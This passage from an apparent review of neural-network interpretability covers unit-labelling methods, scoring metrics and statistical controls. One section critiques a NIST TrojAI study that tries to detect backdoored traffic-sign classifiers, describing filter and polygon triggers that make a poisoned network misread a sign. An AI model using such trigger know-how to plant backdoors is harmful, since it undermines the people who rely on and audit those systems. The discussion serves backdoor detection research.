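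At least 80 per cent of the judges said "yes" for 4.3 per cent of the units in conv5, 3.1 per cent in fc6 and 59.3 per cent in the output layer. When judges recognised something in a unit's images, their name for it agreed with the class of the unit's most activating photograph in 95 per cent of cases for the output layer, 34 per cent for conv5 and 23 per cent for fc6. For one conv5 unit, the judges saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

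This test misses about 40 per cent of the units in the output layer. Each output unit has a known class, but the judges failed to recognise a common object for these units. The figures for the hidden layers are therefore probably too low as well, though that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Network Dissection's raters accepted labels for 54 per cent of conv5 units, but Gale and colleagues' judges recognised something in only 4 per cent. The two networks had different training images, but much of the difference probably comes from which answers each study allowed. Network Dissection allows labels such as "striped" or "wheel", whereas Gale and colleagues' judges could accept only whole objects, animals and places. The two results are compatible if most conv5 units respond to something that people can describe but few respond to a whole object.

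### Finding a label by logical search

Concept induction uses a program to search for a logical description of the images that activate a unit. It needs only a list of the objects in each image, not pixel labels. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applied it to scene photographs from the collection ADE20K. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure on another collection, SUN2012, in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They examined a hidden layer of 64 units in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and snowy mountain.

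For each unit, they put the images that activate it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum into a positive set $P$, and those that activate it to at most 20 per cent into a negative set $N$. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) gives the example of a unit with a maximum of 10.90, for which the two limits are 8.72 and 2.18. The program then looks for an expression that applies to the positive images and not to the negative ones. It can use background knowledge, here a hierarchy of concepts taken from Wikipedia, to move from the listed objects to more general terms. It ranks the candidates by

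$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}$$

where $Z_1$ contains the positive images that the expression fits and $Z_2$ the negative images that it does not fit.

High coverage alone is weak evidence. With 10 positive and 490 negative images, for instance, an expression that fits no image would have a coverage of 0.98. Confirmation on new images therefore matters more. Sen Sarma and colleagues collected up to 100 images per label from Google and tested the unit on 80 per cent of them. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of these test images activated the unit. They used the remaining images for a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of activations, to check whether the label's images activate the unit more than images for other labels do.

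They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units, and 29 of these labels also passed the statistical test. The three that failed were "cars", "plant" and "field". On the smaller set of images used for that test, 5 of the 32 units fell below the 80 per cent threshold.

Between 23 and 78 per cent of images for other labels also activated the confirmed units, depending on the unit. The "dishwasher" unit is the clearest case, activated by 96 per cent of its own images and 25 per cent of others. For "fence" the figures are 99 and 78 per cent. "Activates" appears to mean any value above zero, because the published median for other images is zero for every unit activated by fewer than half of those images, and positive for all the rest. This is a much lower threshold than the 80 per cent of the maximum that defined the positive set.

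Some labels are names of the network's own classes, such as "snowy mountain" for six units and "skyscraper" for two. Others name things typical of one class, such as "toilet", "bidet" and "toilet tissue" for bathrooms. Photographs of toilet tissue often show a bathroom, so a unit that responded to bathrooms in general could pass the test for "toilet tissue". A unit labelled "broccoli, cheese" may likewise respond to kitchens or dining rooms. The test would need pictures of bathrooms without toilet tissue, and of toilet tissue outside bathrooms, to separate the object from its surroundings.

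Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, applied the method to sound. They trained one network to recognise five music genres and another to recognise five instruments, and examined the 32 units in the last hidden layer of each. The networks receive 57 acoustic measurements for each three-second clip. Das and Hitzler turned some of these measurements into words. For example, they called a clip "loud" if its energy was in the top quarter of the training clips and "soft" if it was in the bottom quarter. The labels are combinations of these words, such as "noisy and soft", so they describe properties that several genres or instruments can share.

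They confirmed 9 of the 32 genre units and 10 of the 32 instrument units. Of these, 7 genre units and 9 instrument units passed the statistical test. Only half of the label's clips had to activate the unit, but each of those clips had to reach 60 per cent of the unit's maximum, so the standard is not simply lower than in the image study. At most 10 per cent of the other clips reached that level for the confirmed genre units, and at most 30 per cent for the confirmed instrument units. The main weakness is the sample of 10 clips per unit, because a result of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 81 per cent.

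For comparison, Das and Hitzler list 19 of 64 units in the ADE20K study and 23 of 64 in a text classifier. Most units therefore have no validated label under these procedures.

### Testing the scores

All of these methods need a score for how well a label fits, and that score can be misleading. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to score free-text labels, for which there may be no annotated images. A text-to-image model generates pictures of what the label describes, and the researcher compares the unit's activations for these pictures with its activations for ordinary control photographs. One score, the AUC, is the probability that a random synthetic picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph does. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of images, divided by the standard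 deviation of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random labels between 0.44 and 0.49. They then scored several automatic labelling methods on hidden units near the output. INVERT, which selects the dataset label with the highest AUC, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which writes descriptions such as "white areas", averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from the 0.5 expected by chance. In ResNet18, scores generally fell towards the lower layers.

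Distinguishing a correct label from a random one is an easy test, however. A more realistic mistake is a label that is somewhat too narrow or too broad, which Oikarinen and colleagues imitated in their two tests by deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones. They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets. Suppose that such a unit is fully active for 1,000 pets in a collection of 100,000 images and inactive otherwise, that 500 of the pets are dogs, and that the collection contains 2,000 animals in all. The table shows how five scores rate three labels. (The numbers are invented.)

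| Label | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog (too narrow) | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| animal (too broad) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because almost all images are neither pets nor animals and every label gets those right. AUC penalises "animal" but not "dog". The 500 cats that the label "dog" leaves out disappear among 99,000 images that do not activate the unit. F1 and IoU ignore the images that neither fit the label nor activate the unit, so they drop clearly in both cases. Correlation uses all the images but measures the overlap relative to how much the label and the activation each vary:

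$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it does not, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations.

Oikarinen and colleagues required a score to drop for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of both tests. The only scores that passed were correlation, F1, cosine similarity, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The kind of AUC used in CoSy failed because it dropped for only 53 per cent of real units when half the labels were missing. Cosine similarity passed, but it has the drawback of depending heavily on a unit's average activation.

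Changing the formula would not fully fix CoSy, because a researcher knows which pictures the generator made for the label but not which control photographs also fit it. If the pet unit were labelled "dog", synthetic dogs would activate it as strongly as synthetic pets would, so the test would not show that the label is too narrow.

The choice of inputs can also make a good scoring method less reliable. Several studies of language models compute the correlation on a sample in which half the texts are those that activate the unit most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, with this sampling, correlation detected the added wrong labels for only 60 per cent of units, compared with nearly 100 per cent under uniform sampling.

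These results support Network Dissection's use of IoU to choose between labels, but its threshold of 0.04 is still easy to meet. The coverage used in concept induction is the same as accuracy, which failed both tests. Concept induction's confirmation step compares how often the label's images activate the unit with how often other images do. This amounts to measuring informedness, which often fails to detect when a label is too narrow.

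### How well labels fit by the better scores

Human studies usually show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most, so they measure only what share of those inputs fit the label. This share is the precision defined earlier, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit is active. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, they instead used human judgements to estimate the correlation over all images. Labelling every image would have cost too much, so they showed raters mainly the images that most affect the estimate and corrected for the uneven sampling. They tested five labelling methods on 100 units in each of two ImageNet networks.

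The best method, which describes a unit by the concept that best predicts its whole range of activations, averaged a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation. Part of the shortfall arises because raters make mistakes (in about 13 per cent of answers in a trial) and because a yes-or-no label cannot reproduce different degrees of activation, but these labels still leave most of a typical unit's behaviour unexplained.

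In an automated version of the same test, Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. The method's vocabulary probably lacks the animal species that late ImageNet units respond to. One class label per unit is not enough either. In ResNet-50, it gave an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for a weighted sum of about four labels. This fits the earlier finding that many hidden units respond to something several classes share.

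A label can score well on CoSy and still have a low correlation. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels, a text-to-image model to illustrate them, and the unit's activations to refine the proposals over ten rounds. Its labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, the highest of four methods, but their average correlation on real photographs was only about 0.05. That correlation was also the highest of the four, but the method with the lowest AUC had the second-highest correlation. LINE's CoSy scores fell when it used a different image generator from the benchmark's.

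Correlations from different studies are not directly comparable. For essentially the same layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of 0.19 in the automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues and about 0.03 in the one by Zaigrajew and colleagues. Both studies used the same family of models to judge whether a label fits an image, so the difference may come from how they turned the models' output into labels. The rankings within each study are more informative than the absolute values.

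Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by using an image generator to remove the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activation of the units with those labels to almost zero. The generator sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so an unchanged activation does not prove that a label is wrong. When the edit works, it can separate an object from its usual surroundings, which the web images for "toilet tissue" could not do.

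## Recording every unit's response to the training images: the NIST traffic-sign study

Labelling methods look at one unit at a time, and most hidden units end up without a label that fits well. A team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead measured how much of the whole network each class of training images activates, without labelling the units. The team's paper, *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, is probably the fullest attempt to explain how a network encodes its training data using only its responses to classes. *Explaining poisoned AI models* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2025) republished the work as a book chapter. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government programme on detecting trojans called TrojAI, includes a condensed version with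 the same main counts.

Reese and colleagues wanted to find trojans. They assume that a trojan acts as a hidden class and takes up some of the network's capacity, so certain parts of the network should respond in more varied ways than they would without it. They cite earlier work that disabled trojans by pruning (removing parts of the network). If the assumption holds, a record of how each class uses each part should reveal that a trojan exists and where it is.

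### From activations to a utilization score

The study measures whole operations, such as one convolution with all its feature maps, and calls each operation a computation unit. In the studies described so far, each feature map would count as a separate unit. The study looks most closely at layer1.2.conv2, an operation in the deep image classifier ResNet101. This operation has 64 feature maps, or channels, with 56 × 56 positions each. At every position, the study records which channels are above zero ("on") and which are not ("off"). This on/off pattern is a tensor-state.

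One photograph gives 3,136 tensor-states, one for each position, and 2,500 photographs of the same sign give 7.84 million. Each tensor-state records only whether each of the 64 channels is on or off, so an activation of 0.1 counts the same as one of 80. There are $2^{64}$ possible tensor-states, or about 18 quintillion. Unlike the measures for single units, this recording captures combinations of channels.

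Utilization expresses how many of the possible tensor-states a class produces, and how evenly. The study defines it in three ways. For an operation with $D$ channels, let $q_i$ be the share of observations that show tensor-state $i$:

$$\eta^{state} = \frac{\text{number of different tensor-states observed}}{2^D}$$

$$\eta^{H} = \frac{-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i}{D}$$

$$\eta^{KLDiv} = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{2^D}$$

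The formula for $\eta^{state}$ only counts tensor-states. The entropy score $\eta^H$ also depends on their frequencies, and reaches 1 if all possible tensor-states are equally common. The divergence $\eta^{KLDiv}$ measures how far the observed frequencies are from that even spread, so it decreases as they become more even.

Suppose, for example, that an operation has three channels, and so eight possible tensor-states, and that a class produces eight observations: 101 four times, 100 twice, and 001 and 000 once each. Half of the possible tensor-states occur, so $\eta^{state}$ is 0.5. The entropy is 1.75 bits out of a possible 3, so $\eta^H$ is 0.58, and $\eta^{KLDiv}$ is 1.25 bits. If another class produces 010 four times, 011 twice, and 110 and 111 once each, it has the same three scores even though the two classes have no tensor-state in common, because utilization measures how varied the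 responses to a class are, not which responses occur.

The three formulas also provide fewer than three separate measurements, and the entropy score is the informative one. Because $p_i$ is the same for every tensor-state, the divergence simplifies to $D(1-\eta^H)$, so it ranks the classes at any one operation in exactly the reverse order of the entropy score. The plain count is of little practical use in a large network. One sign produced 5,366,576 different tensor-states at layer1.2.conv2, which is only about three in every ten trillion possible ones.

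The printed definition of $q_i$ must contain a slip. Reese and colleagues divide each count by the number of possible tensor-states, but then the shares would not add up to one and the entropy score would be practically zero. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020), in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, divide by the number of data points. The published scores of around 33 per cent make sense only if the traffic-sign study did the same.

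For each class, the study lists the utilization of every operation and calls this list the class encoding. ResNet101 has 286 measuring points, so each class encoding consists of 286 numbers. Together, the class encodings form the network's fingerprint, which contains 4,862 numbers for a ResNet101 with 17 classes.

Schaub and Hotaling (2020) introduced the entropy score in *Assessing Intelligence in Artificial Neural Networks* to find out whether a layer is larger than its task requires. They took the idea from research on human intelligence, in which people who scored higher at Tetris had lower brain metabolism while playing. Using the score together with accuracy, they picked out a network for handwritten digits that had 1,392 parameters and classified 96.84 per cent of test images correctly. The most accurate network of the same type had 43 million parameters and reached 99.16 per cent.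 A measure of spare capacity can help in choosing a network's size even if it reveals nothing about what the network has learned, but the traffic-sign study relies on the score to reveal that too.

### Clean and filtered signs in ResNet101

The study's main design covers 108 trained networks of three architectures, some clean and some trojaned. The networks sort synthetic images of traffic signs into 75 or 95 classes, with 2,500 images per class. A program makes the images by placing pictures of real or invented signs on street scenes from video collections and varying the cropping, geometry and blending.

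The most detailed results come from layer1.2.conv2 in ResNet101 and a sign that the study calls "STOP pedestrian crossing". The trigger is the Kelvin filter, an Instagram photo effect that shifts a picture towards green, brown and orange. It makes the trojaned network mistake the sign for another sign chosen in advance.

| Images of the sign | Observations | Different tensor-states | Share of observations |
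|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7,840,000 | 5,366,576 | 68% |
| Filtered | 7,840,000 | 3,734,889 | 48% |

The filtered images produced 30 per cent fewer tensor-states than the clean ones. Only 35 tensor-states occurred more than 100 times for both kinds of image. Reese and colleagues point out that, to a person, the signs look very similar with or without the filter, and conclude that this operation uses "completely different" features to characterise the two kinds. They also report that utilization in the network's first few operations was about 10 percentage points lower for the filtered class than for the clean one.

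These counts show that the operation responds differently to the two kinds of image, which is a response claim. The team goes further and concludes that the class encodings explain how the network has encoded poisoned training data. This is an origin claim, and several features of the measurement and the design make it hard to support.

### The ceiling set by the number of images

The entropy score depends heavily on how many images the researcher uses. A class with 7.84 million observations cannot produce more than 7.84 million different tensor-states, however many are possible. The entropy is highest if every observation is different, so at layer1.2.conv2

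$$\eta^H \le \frac{\log_2(56 \times 56 \times 2{,}500)}{64} = \frac{22.9}{64} = 35.8\%$$

The reported scores at this operation are around 33 per cent, and they could not have been much higher with this number of images. They therefore don't show that the sign uses a third of the operation's capacity. To reach 100 per cent, the team would have needed about six quadrillion photographs of the sign. This calculation, like the others in this part, is not from the study.

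Schaub and Hotaling had encountered the same limit in fully connected layers, which produce one state per image. When they ran 60,000 training images through large fully connected layers, they found exactly 60,000 states. With that many states, a layer of 1,024 neurons could score at most 1.6 per cent, even if every image produced a different pattern.

An appendix to the NIST study reports that utilization grows with the logarithm of the number of images, as expected from its ceiling. Doubling the number of images raises the ceiling at layer1.2.conv2 by one bit out of 64, or 1.6 percentage points. Utilization can therefore be compared between two classes only if they have the same number of images, as they do in this study, which uses 2,500 per class.

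Different operations in one network are not comparable even then. The table gives the ceiling for four operations in a standard ResNet101.

| Operation | Channels | Positions per image | Observations from 2,500 images | Highest possible entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 31.36 million | 38.9% |
| layer1.2.conv2 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 7.84 million | 35.8% |
| layer1.2.conv3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 7.84 million | 8.9% |
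| layer4.2.conv3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 122,500 | 0.8% |

The study shows class encodings as diagrams of the network, coloured from dark blue for 1 per cent to dark red for 31 per cent. Much of that range comes from the sizes of the operations. An operation near the output has many channels and few positions, so it appears blue for every class, whatever the network has learned.

Near the ceiling, scores can also differ only slightly between classes. Two signs scored 33.2 and 33.6 per cent. According to the study's appendix on retraining, scores in this part of the network vary by up to 1.34 points when the same network is trained again, more than three times the gap between the two signs. Even the large drop in the number of tensor-states for filtered images, from 5,366,576 to 3,734,889, would lower the maximum possible entropy score only from 34.9 to 34.1 per cent.

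The ceiling matters much less in the first few operations, where some scores lie between 16 and 19 per cent, far below the limit of 38.9 per cent for conv1. These scores therefore reflect how repetitive the responses are. The drop of about 10 points for filtered images is too large to be explained by retraining, at least if these operations vary about as much as layer1.2 does. It probably reflects a real difference in the responses, whatever its cause.

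### What the frequent tensor-states have in common

The overlap of 35 counts only tensor-states that occurred more than 100 times, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network handles clean and filtered signs separately. The clean images produced 5,366,576 different tensor-states in 7.84 million observations, so at most about 24,700 of these can have occurred more than 100 times. The comparison therefore leaves out at least 99.5 per cent of the different tensor-states for clean images and at least 98.9 per cent of those for filtered images.

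It also requires an exact match on all 64 channels. Suppose the filter left each channel's on/off value unchanged with 95 per cent probability, independently of the other channels. A tensor-state would then survive intact only $0.95^{64}$, or 3.8 per cent, of the time, although on average only about three of the 64 channels would have changed. Real channels are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the example shows that nearly all exact matches can be lost even when the responses remain very similar. To show that the features are completely different, the team would have to report how many channels differ between a clean image and its filtered counterpart. If each channel were on half the time, two unrelated tensor-states would differ in about 32 channels.

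The team marked the frequent tensor-states in red on sample images to see where they occur. For the clean sign, they lie in the sky, on unshadowed parts of the road, and in a few clusters inside the sign. For the filtered sign, the same tensor-states cover the sky, road and interior of the sign together, because the filter makes the colours of these areas more alike. When the team marked only the tensor-states that were frequent for both kinds of image, almost nothing remained except a few pixels in a yellowish tree and on the sign's red rim.

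This check is one of the more useful parts of the study because it shows that the class encoding describes the whole picture. Every position counts equally, so if a sign fills a tenth of the picture, nine tenths of the observations come from the street scene behind it. Reese and colleagues respond that backgrounds can matter for accurate prediction, citing a study by Xiao and others. That is true of ordinary photographs, in which boats usually appear on water, but the program chose the backgrounds in this collection at random, so they carry no systematic information about the class. The sky and the road may well account for most of a sign's utilization score, which would also help explain why two different signs score almost the same.

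### One clean fingerprint and three trojaned ones

To test whether fingerprints can reveal a trojan, the team compared four ResNet101 networks, each with 17 classes. They came from a TrojAI collection of 1,008 networks, half of them trojaned. One of the four was clean. The triggers for the other three were the Kelvin filter, two other Instagram filters (Gotham and Lomo), and two coloured polygons placed on the sign.

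The overall distribution of utilization values was about the same in all four networks, except in three narrow bands. All three trojaned networks had values between 16 and 18, between 18.5 and 19, and between 29.5 and 31.5 per cent, whereas the clean network had none. The values in the two lower bands came from the first few operations, and those in the highest band came mainly from layer1.2.conv2 and the normalization step after it. The team suggests looking at these operations for the difference between clean and poisoned classes.

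One clean network is not enough to tell what is typical of clean networks. If trojans had no effect on utilization and one of the four networks happened to lack certain values, there would be a one in four chance that it was the clean one. The bands were also not specified in advance, and some gaps are bound to appear among the 4,862 values in each fingerprint. The highest band is only two points wide and lies in the part of the network where retraining alone can shift the scores by up to 1.34 points.

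The four networks had also learned different signs. The signs were assigned to the 17 classes at random, so Reese and colleagues note that the fingerprints cannot be compared value by value. A gap in the clean network's values might therefore come from its particular set of signs. The TrojAI collection contained about 500 clean networks, which would have allowed a much better test. A researcher could set the bands using some of the networks, then count how often those bands correctly sort the rest into clean and trojaned.

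The comparison may have stayed so small because of the computing time and memory required. Reese and colleagues report that running 2,500 images through one ResNet101 with all 286 measuring points took about 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory. If every class takes that long, a fingerprint with 17 classes takes about seven hours.

### The comparison that would separate the filter from the trojan

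The Kelvin filter changes every pixel of the picture. Any network that responds to colour, including one that has never seen the filter, should produce different tensor-states for a filtered image. To find out how much of the difference comes from the trojan, one needs both kinds of network and both kinds of image:

| | Clean images | Filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean network** | Ordinary response to the sign | Effect of the filter on a network that has not learned the trojan (not measured) |
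| **Trojaned network** | Response to the sign after learning the trojan | Effect of the filter and of the trojan together |

The study did not show filtered images to a clean network. If $N$ is the number of different tensor-states, the part of the change that is due to the trojan would be

$$\big(N_{\text{trojaned, filtered}} - N_{\text{trojaned, clean}}\big) - \big(N_{\text{clean, filtered}} - N_{\text{clean, clean}}\big)$$

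If applying the filter also reduced a clean network's count from 5.4 million tensor-states to 3.7 million, the expression would be about zero, and the drop would reflect only what the filter does to a photograph. If the clean network's count stayed at 5.4 million, the drop would be due to what the trojaned network had learned. The published counts are consistent with both possibilities.

Reese and colleagues attribute the lower utilization to the filter's reduced range of colours, which leads to fewer different tensor-states. This is plausible, but it concerns the photographs and would apply equally to a clean network. The most prominent finding, a decrease, also fits poorly with the team's expectation that a hidden class would increase the utilization of some operations. Utilization may still have increased in other operations, and the filter could have masked an increase in the early ones,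 but nobody can tell without the missing measurement.

A polygon would be a better trigger for this purpose. It covers only a small part of the sign and leaves the colours of the sky, the road and the rest of the sign unchanged, so a colour change could not explain a difference at those positions in the early layers.

The study's forerunner, by Bajcsy and colleagues, had a better design in this respect. They trained very small networks to sort points on a plane into blue and orange. A trojan was a patch of wrongly coloured points inside one class's region. They trained one network with the patch and one without, then ran the same trojan-free points through both, so any difference in their responses had to come from the networks.

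For an orange patch in the blue region, the divergence for blue points was at least 0.454 bits lower in the trojaned network at every layer, so the network used more of its capacity for blue, as the team had predicted. For orange points, the divergence was at least 0.702 bits higher. A patch 2.25 times as large changed the differences by factors of 2.37 and 2.24, as expected if the patch caused them. But retraining the same network from new random weights gave an average standard deviation of up to about 0.46 bits, so the smallest of these differences is no larger than the noise. In a harder task with the two classes arranged as interlocking spirals, some differences were as small as 0.03 bits, too small to detect.

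Even this design shows only that the two networks respond differently. Neither study ablates the operations that stand out to test whether the wrong answer depends on them, so the claim that the network uses them remains untested. The team could have applied the earlier study's design directly to the traffic signs by running the same photographs, with and without the filter, through a clean network and a trojaned one that had learned the same signs.

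*AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* acknowledges that it did not use matched pairs of clean and filtered images or run randomization tests. Randomization tests repeat a measurement on networks with random weights or random labels to find out how much of the pattern appears without any learning of the classes.

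## Controls for patterns that do not come from learning

Units can respond differently to different classes even if the network has learned nothing about those classes. The cause may be luck, the network's architecture, or the researcher's choice of axes and test images. A researcher can check for such a cause by removing either it or the learning and repeating the measurement.

### Selectivity by chance

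In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after this study, attributes the result to running many separate tests without correcting for their number, which allows some to succeed by luck.

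A search for class-selective units can find some by chance because it involves many tests. Among $m$ tests with no real effect, an average of $m\alpha$ will pass a significance threshold of $\alpha$. A network with 1,000 units and 100 classes has 100,000 unit-class pairs. If no unit's activity were related to any class, a threshold of $p < 0.05$ would still produce about 5,000 "selective" pairs. If the tests were independent, each unit would have a 99.4 per cent chance of passing for at least one class, so a researcher could assign a class to almost every unit.

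The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.0000005. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but it also discards many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha$$

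and accepts everything up to that rank. Suppose that 600 of the 100,000 pairs have a p-value of 0.0003 or less. Luck would produce about 30 such pairs, or 5 per cent of the 600, so the method accepts them all. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which tests many possible effects of edits to prompts, describes this method as much less conservative than Bonferroni and common in exploratory work.

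Units in one layer share their inputs, so tests on them are not independent. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses a stricter version of the method that is valid under any kind of dependence and divides the threshold by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, which is about 12 for 100,000 tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) handles dependence with "knockoffs", artificial variables that are correlated with one another in the same way as the real ones but have no true association with the label. The knockoffs' measured associations with the label show how strong an association can look when there is none.

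A simpler safeguard is to use one set of images to find the units and another to test them. At a threshold of 0.001, about 100 false pairs would appear by chance in the example. If the researcher tests these again on new images at a threshold of 0.05, about five should pass.

Chance does not explain every published result. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested 32 labels at the 0.05 level without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons, and 29 passed, when only one or two would be expected to pass by chance.

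A selectivity index has no threshold for significance, and because it always uses the class with the highest average, it is above zero even for a unit whose activity is unrelated to class. Shuffling the labels of the test images shows how high the index can be by chance. Suppose a unit is equally active for a random 5 per cent of images and inactive for the rest, and there are 1,000 classes with five images each. There is a 69 per cent chance that at least three images in some class activate the unit, which would make the index at least 0.85. With 50 images per class, the index would typically be between 0.5 and 0.6. (These calculations are not from a published study.) The medians of about 0.9 that Kanda and colleagues found with five images per class therefore need a comparison with shuffled labels.

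### Selectivity in untrained networks

A correction for multiple tests removes patterns that are due to luck, but units in a network with random weights can still have real preferences. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave 100 untrained copies of AlexNet grey-scale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. They counted every position of every feature map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures ($p < 0.001$, uncorrected). Luck alone would produce about 43 significant units, and half of those would respond less to faces than to the other pictures.

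If two kinds of picture differ consistently, some random combinations of pixels will reflect the difference, so units in a network with random weights can respond more to one kind than the other. Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in an untrained network even though they had matched the pictures for brightness, contrast, size and position, so none of these explains the selectivity. The share of face-selective units rose from 0.008 per cent in the first layer to 0.58 per cent in the fifth. An increase in selectivity with depth therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything.

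Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, set a much stricter standard. They required a unit to respond more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category, with a t-value above 7 ($p \approx 7 \times 10^{-12}$), and checked its preference on an independent set of images. They found such units in 36 trained networks of many designs but in none of 20 untrained ones. When they lowered the threshold to 3 ($p \approx 0.003$), some units in untrained networks passed, but their preferences did not consistently carry over to the new images. They conclude that training is essential for category selectivity.

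The counts in the two studies are compatible, because Baek and colleagues' threshold is close to the lower of the other study's two thresholds. The studies disagree about whether the preferences extend to new images, since Baek and colleagues report that their units also preferred faces from four other sets. Together, the results suggest that architecture alone can produce weak preferences, while strong ones need training. A trained network's selectivity value is therefore much more informative when compared with the value for an untrained copy.

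Partly trained networks are another comparison. Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to AlexNet at many points as it trained on scene images. Units with object and part labels began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set. This is strong evidence that those labels depend on training.

Randomization tests became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained the same kind of network on randomly permuted labels. This network reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but did no better than guessing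 on new ones.

The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Judging the maps by eye was also unreliable. With two other methods, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, although the correlation between the old and new maps, keeping positive and negative values distinct, had fallen to about zero.

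The second test could also be applied to class-selective units, but only with images the network was not trained on. A network that has memorised random labels must separate its training images into meaningless classes, so it may well have units that look selective for those classes on those images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the random-weight test depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. If each picture has only one prominent object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it, so a method can fail the test because of the pictures.

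*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 0.048, so the test doesn't have to be expensive. The paper applies it to probes, with 100 random copies per task:

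- **Sentiment:** Probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Geography:** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The vectors that represent the words at the input already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. After passing through random layers they still accounted for about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that.

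A label for the trained network can be true even if a random network passes the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech. Much of this information is already present in the input and survives a pass through random layers, so both networks contain it. Similarly, if an untrained copy of the traffic-sign network also had a unit that responded to red, the trained network's unit would still respond to red, and the network might well use it. The researcher would lose evidence that the unit came from training, although training may still have built it anew.

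### Units compared with other directions

A layer with 256 units represents each position of an image as a point with 256 coordinates. The units are the axes of this space. A researcher could also pick any other direction, which is a weighted sum of units, and look at the images that score highest along it. If most directions were as easy to name as the units, the units would not be special.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's output $f(x)$ by a random rotation $Q$ and ran Network Dissection on the result. The rotation loses no information. If the rest of the network computes $g(f(x))$, a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers:

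$$g\big(Q^{T} Q f(x)\big) = g(f(x))$$

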